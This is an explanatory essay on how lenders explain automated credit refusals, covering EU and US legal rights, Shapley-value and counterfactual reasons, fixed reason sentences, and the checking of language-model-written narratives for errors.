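The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For the loan applicant, it could be the level of credit use at which the lender would have approved her. The suggestion is useful, but it leaves the company a good deal of choice about which change to report. The lender might truthfully report that a much higher income would have changed the result, even if the applicant has no way to raise her income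 that much. It might never mention that paying off a credit card, which she could do, would also have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court accepted that secrecy can limit what a person receives, but held that the company cannot decide this alone. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a country may not settle the question in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access wherever it would endanger a business secret. The ruling gives applicants some protection against vague explanations, since someone other than the company can compare the explanation with the method.

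The GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court interpreted this broadly, holding that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. The loan example clearly qualifies, since the lender refuses everyone above 30%. If an officer really weighed each application and treated the 60% as one consideration among many, the applicant's claim would be much weaker.

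### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

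The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose bank blocked a payment after a fraud alert could not rely on the right. The right also does not usually cover software that helps a doctor diagnose a disease, because such software usually counts as high-risk under the separate rules for medical devices, which Article 86 does not mention.

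Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A loan applicant may therefore have to rely first on the GDPR, or on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

The date from which Article 86 applies is open to argument. The act originally set 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III, until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay confined to Chapter III would leave its date unchanged. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Chapter III. A lender could argue that, until that rule applies, no credit model is legally high-risk, so nobody has a right under Article 86 to an explanation. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.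 Until a court or the legislature settles the point, an applicant who has a claim under the GDPR would do better to rely on that claim.

### A draft notice

Suppose the lender has calculated that credit use and late payments were the principal reasons for refusing the applicant, and drafts this letter:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are:
>
> - You are using 85% of the credit available to you.
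> - You have made 2 late payments.
>
> We obtained this information from a credit reporting agency.

In the United States, the two reasons would probably satisfy the law. They are specific, describe inputs the model scored, and give more detail than the official comments require. But leaving out the short credit history would break the rule if it had mattered as much as the late payments. The letter also lacks the standard statement that the law forbids discrimination in lending, with the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. It should also identify the credit reporting agency, explain that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it, and disclose any credit score the lender used.

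The GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case depends on the applicant asking for an explanation. If she did, this letter would be a poor answer. It omits two of the four inputs, her income and the length of her credit history, and doesn't mention that a model combined all four into a 60% risk of default. She also couldn't tell how much the 85% mattered. The lender could fix most of this by adding a few plain sentences about the model and this one: "If you had been using less than __% of your credit, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your application." To fill in the blank, the lender would have to run the model again with lower values for credit use.

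The letter's most obvious omission under Article 86 would be the model's role. The applicant cannot tell from the letter whether a person considered her case or whether the lender automatically refuses everyone above 30%. The lender would have to describe that rule, since it decided the outcome. But none of these laws clearly requires the lender to justify setting the limit at 30% instead of 40%.

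## Calculating the reasons and putting them into fixed sentences

The draft letter assumed that the lender already knew which inputs had counted most against the applicant. Lenders can find this out by calculating how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. They then choose which contributions to mention and print a prepared phrase for each one. This is the oldest of the four ways of explaining a decision in words and the easiest to check, because anyone with the model and the application can repeat every step.

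### Calculating the contributions

Suppose the loan model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the applicant's log-odds of default. The odds are the chance that she defaults divided by the chance that she repays, so a 60% chance of default means odds of 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 0.4 in this case. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and smaller chances have negative log-odds. The lender's limit of 30% corresponds to about −0.85.

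An applicant with average values for all four inputs scores −2.0, which means a 12% chance of default. To explain why the refused applicant scores so much higher, the lender subtracts the average from her value for each input and multiplies the difference by the model's weight for that input.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use (%) | 85 | 35 | 0.03 | +1.5 |
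| Late payments | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Credit history (years) | 3 | 8 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Income (thousands) | 54 | 44 | −0.04 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 2.4, which raises the score from −2.0 to 0.4, equivalent to an estimate of 60%. Her income is above average, so it lowered the estimate.

The lender works in log-odds because, in percentage points, the effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Raising an average applicant's credit use to 85% would increase the estimate by 26 percentage points if done first and by 35 if done after the other three changes. In log-odds, the increase is 1.5 either way.

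In many models the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single weight to multiply by. Developers then often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Imagine someone who has to guess the model's output and learns the inputs one at a time. Each new input changes her guess, by an amount that may depend on what she already knows. The Shapley value of an input is the average change it makes over every possible order. For input k out of n inputs, it is:

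φ(k) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty one, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. SHAP, the common software method, applies this formula to a model's predictions.

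For the loan model, the formula gives the same contributions as the table if the inputs are independent. In that case, the best guess uses the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and the averages for the rest. Learning her credit use replaces 35 with 85 in the sum, which adds 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 whatever else is known, so the average over all orders is also 1.5. In general, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

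Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapt the method to loan refusals at the American bank Wells Fargo. They use a version called Baseline Shapley, which fills in the unknown inputs from one chosen reference case, so the lender only has to run the model on mixtures of the refused application and the reference case. Four inputs require 16 runs and 20 inputs require about a million, which they consider manageable.

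### Choosing and printing the reasons

Income is not on the list of reasons because it lowered the estimate. The other three inputs raised it by a total of 2.8, with more than half of that coming from credit use and 18% from the short credit history. Naming all three would be safer, because Regulation B sets no minimum size for a principal reason. A lender that named only credit use and late payments, as in the draft letter, would have to defend leaving out the short credit history.

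The largest contributions to a score are sometimes not the real reasons for a decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the applicant's score. Similarly, if an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses her after reading her file, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

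The lender then looks up a reason code, a fixed phrase tied to each input. The phrase can be as short as "length of credit history", or it can be a template with blanks for the applicant's value and the average. For the refused applicant, three templates might produce:

> You are using 85% of the credit available to you. The average applicant uses 35%. You have made 2 late payments. The average applicant has made fewer than one. Your credit history is 3 years long. The average applicant's is 8 years long.

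No one has to write anything new for this applicant. But the lender chose to compare her with an average applicant, and a different comparison would have produced different reasons, and so different sentences.

### Choosing the reference case

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly compare refused applicants with the best possible values, or values close to them. Suppose the best possible values are 10% credit use, no late payments, 25 years of credit history and an income of 120,000. The applicant's shortfalls are 2.25 for credit use, 1.0 for late payments, 2.2 for credit history and 2.64 for income. Income, which had counted in her favour, becomes the first reason for refusing her, and late payments fall from second place to last.

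Both calculations are correct, but in Miller's terms they answer different contrastive questions. The first explains why her risk is higher than average, and the second explains why it is not as low as it could be. A refused applicant is unlikely to be asking the second question, because she did not need a perfect record to get the loan.

The official comments on Regulation B describe two acceptable methods. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average for all applicants, as in the first calculation, or compared with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that this second group had, on average, 50% credit use, 1.5 late payments, 7 years of credit history and an income of 44,000. Someone with these values would score −0.9, which corresponds to a 29% chance of default.

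| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed | Compared with the best values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | +1.5 | +1.05 | +2.25 |
| Late payments | +0.8 | +0.25 | +1.0 |
| Credit history | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Income | −0.4 | −0.4 | +2.64 |

The short credit history now ranks above the late payments, because many of the people who barely passed had also paid late. Under the comments, a lender may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these. A lender that compared this applicant with the best values would have difficulty meeting that standard, because income would rank first.

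It is unclear how many lenders follow the comments. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan doubt that firms use either method in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). They also observe that comparing people with averages tends to pick out their most extreme weaknesses rather than near misses they could easily fix.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the approval limit, mainly because a refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused someone rather than approving her. This is a good argument against using the best values as the reference, but the lender still has to decide which successful applicants to use.

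The choice of people to compare a refused applicant with can greatly affect the reasons given. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. Choosing the 50 most similar to the applicant, instead of a random 50, changed the leading reason for 32% of those refused. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%.

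In the most striking case, an applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. The random 50 also used 53% on average, so compared with them, credit use contributed almost nothing and the overdue account was the leading reason. The similar 50 had all paid late too but used only 27% of their credit, so compared with them, credit use was the leading reason.

A lender can also choose the reference to suit the applicant's question. Suppose it approved her last year, when her estimate was 22%. She then used 60% of her credit, had no late payments and a 2-year credit history, and earned the same income. Compared with last year, the late payments added 1.0, the higher credit use added 0.75 and the longer credit history subtracted 0.1. If she asks why she was refused this year but approved last year, the main reason is her late payments, although credit use is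 the main reason when she is compared with the average applicant.

### Calculating what would have changed the decision

To find out what would have got the applicant the loan, which the list of contributions does not show, the lender has to change her inputs and run the model again until the estimated chance of default is no higher than 30%. Her log-odds would have to fall by about 1.25, from 0.4 to −0.85. Each percentage point of credit use adds 0.03, so if nothing else changed, her credit use would have to fall by about 42 points. The lender would approve her at 43%, where the estimate is 29.7%, but not at 44%, where it is 30.4%. It can therefore fill in the blank in its letter with 43%.

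A credit history of about 15 and a half years would also have been enough, as would an income of just over 85,000, even though income was not on her list of reasons. Removing both late payments, the second reason on the list, would have lowered the estimate only to 35%, so she would still have been refused.

Barocas and colleagues trace this difference to two ideas of what a lender owes an applicant. Principal reasons explain what counted against her, while counterfactual explanations describe how she could get a different result. The researchers see no natural way to choose between the two. The applicant would probably want both, and both fit easily into one letter.

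If several changes would have worked, the lender must choose which to report. Programs usually search for the nearest case that the model would approve, but measuring distance requires a common scale for percentage points, years and income. One option is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. If credit use typically varies by 25 points and income by 25,000, the credit use change is 1.7 times the typical variation and the income change is 1.2 times. The program would then report that the applicant needed to earn 31,000 more, although she might find it far easier to pay off a credit card.

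Even sensible advice may not match anything a person can do. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that uses income and length of employment. If an applicant moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment resets to zero, so the raise the letter recommended may not be enough. If she waits for a raise in her current job, both inputs improve, and she needs a smaller raise than the letter suggested. A calculation that changes one input and holds the rest fixed accounts for neither effect.

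It can also recommend a change that improves only the number. For example, doubling the applicant's credit limit would get her approved at 29.4%, although she would owe as much as before.

The lender could avoid choosing which change to suggest to the applicant by reporting every change that would have led to approval. But from the figures for credit use, credit history and income, she could calculate the relative weights of all three. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist methods that reveal the model. They also warn that advice about what to change assumes the model will stay the same. The lender is therefore safer writing "we would have approved your application" than "we will approve your next one".

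### Weight of evidence

Credit scorers have long used another additive measure, called weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose it as a basis for explanations because it always compares one hypothesis with another. For default, it is the logarithm of how much more common a fact is among people who default than among people who repay:

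weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, given default) / P(fact, given repayment) ]

Adding a fact's weight of evidence to the log-odds of an outcome gives the log-odds once the fact is known. Suppose 12% of all borrowers default, which is log-odds of about −2.0. If 30% of those who default use more than 80% of their credit, but only 10% of those who repay do, the weight of evidence is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. For a borrower who uses more than 80% of their credit, the log-odds rise to −0.9, a 29% chance of default. The lender could put this into a fixed sentence: "Borrowers who defaulted were three times as likely to be using more than 80% of their credit as borrowers who repaid."

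The lender can then add the weight of the late payments, but it has to calculate that weight among people who also use most of their credit. Two late payments might be twice as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay, but only 1.3 times as common when both groups use this much credit, because both facts are signs of the same money problems. The weight to add is then 0.26, since adding 0.69 would count part of the evidence twice. The order in which the lender considers the facts changes each fact's share of the total but not the total itself.

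The measure can also compare two alternatives. A doctor can ask how strongly a fever favours flu over a cold, rather than over everything else. It also keeps the starting probability separate from the evidence, which should help people who forget how rare a disease is. But when Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners about a tool based on the measure, some struggled with the idea of a starting probability, and most loan applicants would probably find it harder.

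The traditional version used in credit scoring gives a fact the same weight in every application. In part of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the effect of a long credit history depended on how much credit the person used. The traditional weight had the right direction in only 28% of the cases where credit history made a material difference. Estimating the weight in light of the rest of the record corrected nearly all of these errors.

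As Sudjianto and Burakov define it, weight of evidence describes borrowers rather than the lender's model, which is a more basic limitation for refusal letters. The sentence about borrowers who defaulted could be true even if the model ignored credit use, in which case it would not explain the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov conclude that even their improved version is not a reason for refusal in the legal sense.

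### Where the reasons go wrong

Inputs that measure nearly the same thing can push the main reason down the list. Suppose the loan model had two almost identical measures of credit use, each with half the weight. Each would contribute 0.75, so late payments, at 0.8, would become the first reason, even though the estimate and the facts about the applicant would be the same.

Conversely, one problem can fill most of the list. When Nair and colleagues tested their method on simulated credit card customers, three of the four largest contributions for one refused applicant were different measures of overdue payments. A letter with four reasons would have given much the same reason three times. They recommend treating related inputs as one group, which also avoids running the model on impossible records, such as one with a large balance but 0% credit use.

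But a group of features is harder to put into words. Sudjianto and Burakov combine credit limit, balance and credit use into one group, and point out that the group's contribution does not show which of the three to name. An applicant whose limit is unusually low would learn little if the reason given were "revolving credit".

SHAP can also attribute part of a decision to an input that the model ignores. This happens when the program uses known inputs to predict the unknown ones, instead of treating the inputs as independent. If tenants tend to use more of their credit, for example, housing could receive a positive Shapley value even if its weight in the model were zero. "You rent your home" would then appear as a reason, although Regulation B forbids giving reasons that the model didn't use.

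Other inputs have a plain name that suggests the wrong thing. In Sudjianto and Burakov's case of the overdue account, the applicant's credit history was more than 24 years long, yet its length counted against the applicant in the comparison with the random 50. They had built the simulation so that, among heavy users of credit, people with short histories were less risky. A template reading "Your credit history is too short" would have been plainly wrong. "Length of credit history" would have been accurate and legally sufficient, but almost anyone would have thought it meant the history was too short.

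As a partial remedy, Nair and colleagues want lenders to build models in which risk can only rise with inputs such as late payments and only fall with inputs such as length of credit history. A template can then safely include words like "too many" or "too short". In their test, a neural network with these restrictions predicted new cases slightly better than one without them.

When two inputs matter only in combination, even correct Shapley values can mislead the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, 2 to each input, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the applicant's credit report overstated her credit use, correcting that alone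 could remove the full 4, but the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it could omit inputs that contributed to the decision. If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the list.

Causal wording is another risk, especially in counterfactuals. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares counterfactuals in explainable AI with those in research on cause and effect, and lists causality versus correlation among the differences. A lender can check the statement "With credit use of 43%, our estimate would have been below 30%" by running the model. But the calculation doesn't support "Using less credit will make you less likely to default", which is a claim about the applicant's life rather than the model.

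### The dispute over SHAP

Some researchers doubt that feature attributions can explain complex models. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) give the example of someone who identifies an animal with six legs and four wings as a bee. If it had three wings, she would still think it was a bee, since it might have lost one, but if it had two, she might think it was a fly. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single number for the importance of wings describes how she decides. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter conclude that simple approximations of a model are useful to experts who know where the approximations fail, but can mislead everyone else.

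Jessica Hullman reports a similar objection to SHAP in a 2023 blog post about a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. The method provably gives the right answer for models that add up a separate effect for each input. But in a large neural network, where inputs act in many combinations, each SHAP value averages over so many combinations that it may carry no useful information. SHAP therefore works best where it is least needed, as in the loan model, where the lender could read the contributions directly from the weights.

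Von Luxburg's other objection also applies to the loan model. Different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and a company that would rather hide its reasons can choose the one that suits it. The three reference cases gave three different lists for one applicant, and each list added up exactly to the difference it was meant to explain. A lender could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the reference case before it sees any applications, and by recording both so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

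Shapley values still seem a reasonable way to find the principal reasons when a model has few inputs and limited interactions, as long as the letter makes the comparison clear. The objections are much harder to answer when a model has thousands of interacting inputs, and a short list of reasons may then be a poor summary even if the lender calculates it honestly.

### What fixed sentences do well and badly

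Once the lender has decided how to calculate the reasons, putting them into fixed sentences adds very little error. Two applicants with the same contributions and the same values receive the same words, so they can compare their letters. An auditor can read every template in an afternoon, count how often the lender used each one, and recalculate a sample of cases. A lawyer can approve the wording once instead of checking every letter.

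The templates still need maintenance. If the lender retrains its model and very low credit use also starts to raise the estimate, a template that says "You are using too much of your credit" will sometimes be false. Swartout found the same weakness in canned text. An automatic test can catch these false statements by checking, for every refusal, that the applicant's value lies on the side of the reference that the sentence implies.

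Fixed sentences are also inflexible. The letter lists credit use and late payments as separate facts, even if the applicant missed both payments in the month she reached her credit limit. It cannot mention anything that is not an input to the model. It also does not adapt to what she already knows, and her follow-up questions go unanswered unless someone has prepared templates for them.

Programmers can write extra sentences for common combinations of inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 15 with four inputs to 1,023 with ten. A lender that wants smoother letters can give the calculated contributions to a language model and have it write the text.

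## Having a language model write the explanation

The language model has no part in the lending decision. The loan model estimates the 60% and the lender calculates the contributions as before. The language model then turns them into running text, which researchers call a narrative. Unlike fixed sentences, a narrative can connect reasons and suit its wording to the reader. But a language model can write false statements, so some systems check each draft against the calculation and send faulty ones back for rewriting.

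### The prompt and the letter

The lender has to put everything the language model needs into a prompt, the instructions and data it receives. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a prompt that describes the data, explains what Shapley values mean, and lists the person's value for each input beside the typical value for accepted applicants. It then gives the prediction, the decision threshold, the three largest contributions and the rules for the text. Typical values and units matter because a language model given only "3" and "54" could not tell that the credit history is short or that the income is 54,000.

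For the refused applicant, the prompt might read:

> Write a short letter explaining to an applicant why our model estimated a 60% chance that she would default. We refuse anyone above 30%. A positive contribution raised the estimate compared with an average applicant, and a negative one lowered it.
>
> - Credit use: 85% of available credit (average 35%), contribution +1.5
> - Late payments: 2 (average 0.4), contribution +0.8
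> - Length of credit history: 3 years (average 8), contribution +0.5
> - Yearly income: 54,000 (average 44,000), contribution −0.4
>
> With credit use of 43% and everything else the same, we would have approved her.
>
> Start with the largest contribution. Give her figure for each input and state whether it raised or lowered the estimate. Do not add causes, advice or facts that are not listed here.

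The lender has already worked out the counterfactual, so the language model does not have to calculate anything. A good draft would be:

> We could not approve your application because our model estimated a 60% chance that you would default, and our limit is 30%. The main reason is that you are using 85% of your available credit, while the average applicant uses 35%. Your 2 late payments and your credit history of only 3 years also raised the estimate. Your income of 54,000 is above average and lowered the estimate, but not enough to offset the rest. If you had been using 43% of your credit, with everything else the same, we would have approved you.

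### Checking the draft

The same prompt might also produce a letter with this sentence in place of the one about income:

> Your income of 54,000 also counted against you, as it leaves little room for further repayments.

Her income lowered the estimate, so it did not count against her. The remark about repayments is made up, because the prompt contains nothing about her spending. Most readers would still accept the sentence, because they expect everything in a refusal letter to be a reason for the refusal.

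*How good is my story?* (2024) describes an automatic check. After one language model has written the narrative, another independently extracts the claims in it. For each input, the lender needs to know where it comes in the order of importance, whether the letter presents it as raising or lowering the estimate, and what value the letter gives. An ordinary program can then compare these claims with the calculation:

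| Input | In the faulty letter | In the calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 1st, raised, 85% | 1st, raised, 85% | Correct |
| Late payments | 2nd, raised, 2 | 2nd, raised, 2 | Correct |
| Credit history | 3rd, raised, 3 years | 3rd, raised, 3 years | Correct |
| Income | 4th, raised, 54,000 | 4th, lowered, 54,000 | Wrong direction |

The program returns the draft to the first language model with a note that income lowered the estimate. The new version might read, "Your income of 54,000 lowered the estimate, although it leaves little room for further repayments." This would pass because the program compares only order, direction and value, so the letter would still contain the invented remark about repayments.

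### How often drafts are wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured these errors in narratives written by five language models. The narratives explained unfavourable decisions about 100 people from each of four data sets, which covered loan applicants, employees up for promotion, school students and law school applicants. The table gives the average percentage of claims that were wrong.

| Language model | Wrong value | Wrong direction | Wrong rank | Wrong direction, loans only |
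|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Mistral Large | 5.0 | 10.3 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.5 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 7.1 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 32.2 |

The two most expensive models made the fewest errors, and newer models will probably make even fewer. A lender that chose a small model to save money would misstate the direction of about a third of the main reasons in its letters.

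Most errors in rank only put the right three inputs in the wrong order. Errors in direction are more harmful, and 86% of them, like the faulty letter, presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In the loan data, having no checking account lowered the estimated risk, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. When a language model "corrects" such an effect, the people who need to know about it don't see it, as would have happened with asthma in the pneumonia model that Lipton describes.

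These errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employee data, having 1 to 5 years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini's narratives described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so only 37% of women received a narrative with the right direction for the most important input, compared with 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not have solved this, because the error depended on their experience.

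Invented background is harder to count, and the study gives examples instead of an overall rate. The language model told some students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". It told employees with outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". The prompt may have encouraged the claim about past challenges. For a third of the students, the three largest contributions were all favourable, yet the model had to explain an unfavourable decision. A lender can avoid this problem by always including the largest contributions that counted against the applicant.

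*How good is my story?* separates claims that a program can check against the Shapley values from added assumptions that it cannot. It explores assessing the assumptions with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tried the same measure and found only negligible differences between original and corrected narratives. Even a better version would miss plausible falsehoods, because they are by definition unsurprising.

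### What rewriting can fix

He and Martens also built and tested the full cycle of writing, checking and rewriting. They began with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, each covering four inputs, and the checker found at least one error in 30 of them. In the most successful version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both checked and rewrote the narratives. Only 6 still had reported errors after one rewrite, and 3 after two. That is a 90% reduction, but the researchers had deliberately started with the worst of four sets of drafts, so a lender using a better writing model would have fewer errors to remove.

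The type of feedback affected how well the language models fixed errors. One loan narrative gave the wrong value for savings. The checker reported the error without supplying the right value, and the language model never fixed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could usually find the correct figure in the original prompt, but the other three language models did better with exact instructions. A DeepSeek model left 14 narratives with reported errors when it received only the type of error, and 5 when it also received the correction. Since an ordinary program can write such corrections from the table of contributions, there is little reason to leave them out.

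Some of the remaining reported errors were misreadings by the checker. A football narrative described one input as having "slightly" improved a team's chances and another as giving a "minor" boost, and the checker could not reliably identify which was meant to matter more. When He and Martens allowed up to ten rounds, such misreadings accounted for most of the errors still reported. Having five language models read each narrative and vote reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Plainer wording would help more, because "the second most important reason" is much less ambiguous than "slightly".

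For a lender, it would be worse if the checker approved a false letter. He and Martens did not look for such cases by hand, because an earlier validation had found none. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared 100 of their checker's readings with the narratives and found 94 fully correct. That accuracy is good enough for comparing language models, but a lender sending thousands of letters should still have someone read a sample. The check on values is also lenient, because He and Martens count a vague phrase such as "many late payments" as correct when it contains no number to compare.

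When another language model was added to improve the flow of the text, 28 of the 100 narratives had reported errors after two rewrites, almost as many as at the start, and more inputs were in the wrong order than before. The added model had recommended changes such as grouping all the favourable factors together, or reversing an input's effect to fit common sense. Faithfulness and plausibility can therefore conflict even when nobody wants to mislead the reader. A lender that wants to polish the text should do so before the last check.

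### What readers make of narratives

The best-known early system is XAIstories, which Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) presented in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. It prompted GPT-4 with a table of inputs and Shapley values to write a plausible, fluent story about the prediction in at most eight sentences. Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93% of cases, and data scientists in 78%.

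These figures measure plausibility, since the public saw the story but not the Shapley values. A plausible story can still be inaccurate. The published loan story, for example, says the applicant lives in "their own house", although the table above it lists the housing as rented. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions, and one complained of "postulating beyond the facts".

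A further survey tested understanding by asking 68 people questions about loan decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a chart of Shapley values. With a story, 84% chose the correct one-sentence summary of why the applicant had received the assessment, compared with 34% with a chart. When asked how a change in two inputs would affect the decision, 65% were right with a story and 49% with a chart. A third question showed no clear difference. People took about 11% longer with the stories.

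This is reasonable evidence that narratives help lay readers understand a calculation, but the narratives were compared with a technical chart. A list of fixed sentences might have done just as well, especially on the question about a one-sentence summary.

Martens and colleagues also tested stories based on counterfactuals, using photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. The classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, but the label changed when the researchers blurred a cloud. Given this counterfactual, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. Without it, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape. People judged the stories at least as convincing as their own explanations 75% of the time when GPT-4 was given the counterfactual and 67% when it was not. The difference is small, considering that the stories written without the counterfactual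 were guesses.

Explingo, which Zytek and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one language model, the narrator, to write the text and another, the grader, to mark it for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and fluency. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues from the Singapore bank OCBC, reports that Explingo's users preferred narratives to SHAP charts. A grader can assess fluency, which a simple comparison of numbers cannot, but He and Martens warn that such marks depend heavily on the grader's instructions and can be inconsistent. A program that compares each claim with the calculation is safer for checking directions and values.

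TalkToModel, published by Slack and colleagues in 2023, answers questions instead of writing one complete account. It interprets each question, chooses a suitable calculation and puts the result into words. The refused applicant could ask such a system what would have happened if she had been using 50% of her credit. It would rerun the loan model and answer that her estimate would have been 34%, so the lender would still have refused her. The main new risk is that the system misinterprets her question and correctly answers a different one, which could mislead her as badly as a wrong answer.

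### Fraud alerts and heart failure

OCBC uses narratives to help find money mules, people whose bank accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Its model takes 280 inputs, and analysts review the customers it flags. The analysts found SHAP charts slow to read because they had to know what inputs such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" meant. The bank now sends the ten largest contributions to a language model, which returns a list of warning signs, each tied to named inputs. The analysts said these narratives helped them judge more quickly whether an alert was plausible.

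Before choosing a language model, the bank had evaluators rate narratives that three models wrote about 20 alerts, without knowing which model wrote which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the winner scored 4.2 for factual accuracy and the others 3.65 and 2.55. Common errors included exaggerated Shapley values, some ten times too large, and misread ratios of money received to money sent. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test did not cover narratives about false alerts, where a persuasive story about an innocent customer could do the most damage.

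Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts under the old rules and 89% under the new system. But Zhang and colleagues replaced the detection method when they added the narratives, so this increase does not measure the value of the text. The evidence for the narratives themselves is the ratings and the favourable comments from a team of three analysts.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, applied the idea to predictions of which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. Their system combines Shapley values with the patient's notes, a medical dictionary and a reviewed list of clinical thresholds. To reduce errors, ordinary code writes the parts that state each measurement and its effect, and a language model combines everything into one explanation.

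The narratives scored 0.81 out of 1 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, while a plain text version of the Shapley values scored 0.56. No doctor took part in the scoring. Another language model gave the marks, and the researchers plan to ask clinicians later. The overall scores also conceal an important difference:

| Quality | Shapley values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
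| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Almost all of the improvement was in how the explanation reads rather than in its faithfulness. Oddly, a text that only restated the calculation scored just 0.75 for faithfulness, which suggests that the scores are rough.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the narratives covered 94% of the attribution belonging to the leading inputs selected for the text. That total leaves out small contributions and the abstract codes the model uses to summarise a patient's diagnoses. Mentioning an input is easier than describing it correctly, and the narratives gave the right name, value and direction for about 72% of the required items. A smaller language model sometimes wrote that patients were receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when they were not, even though the prompt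 explained how to read those entries.

### What the calculation cannot support

A narrative can be no more faithful to the model than the numbers in the prompt are. If the lender had compared the applicant with the best possible values, income would have ranked first, and a letter calling it the main reason for refusal would have passed every check described here. He and Martens state that they assume the Shapley values describe the model faithfully, and their measure tests only whether the text agrees with those values.

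Context is a harder problem, because it is much of what makes a narrative worth reading. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish narratives from mere descriptions partly by whether they link causes to effects. "You are using 85% of your credit, which raised our estimate" describes the calculation. Adding "because you would struggle to pay an unexpected bill" makes a claim about the applicant's life, but the loan model has no information about her savings or family. The claim may be true of many borrowers, but the model's estimate would be the same if it were false.

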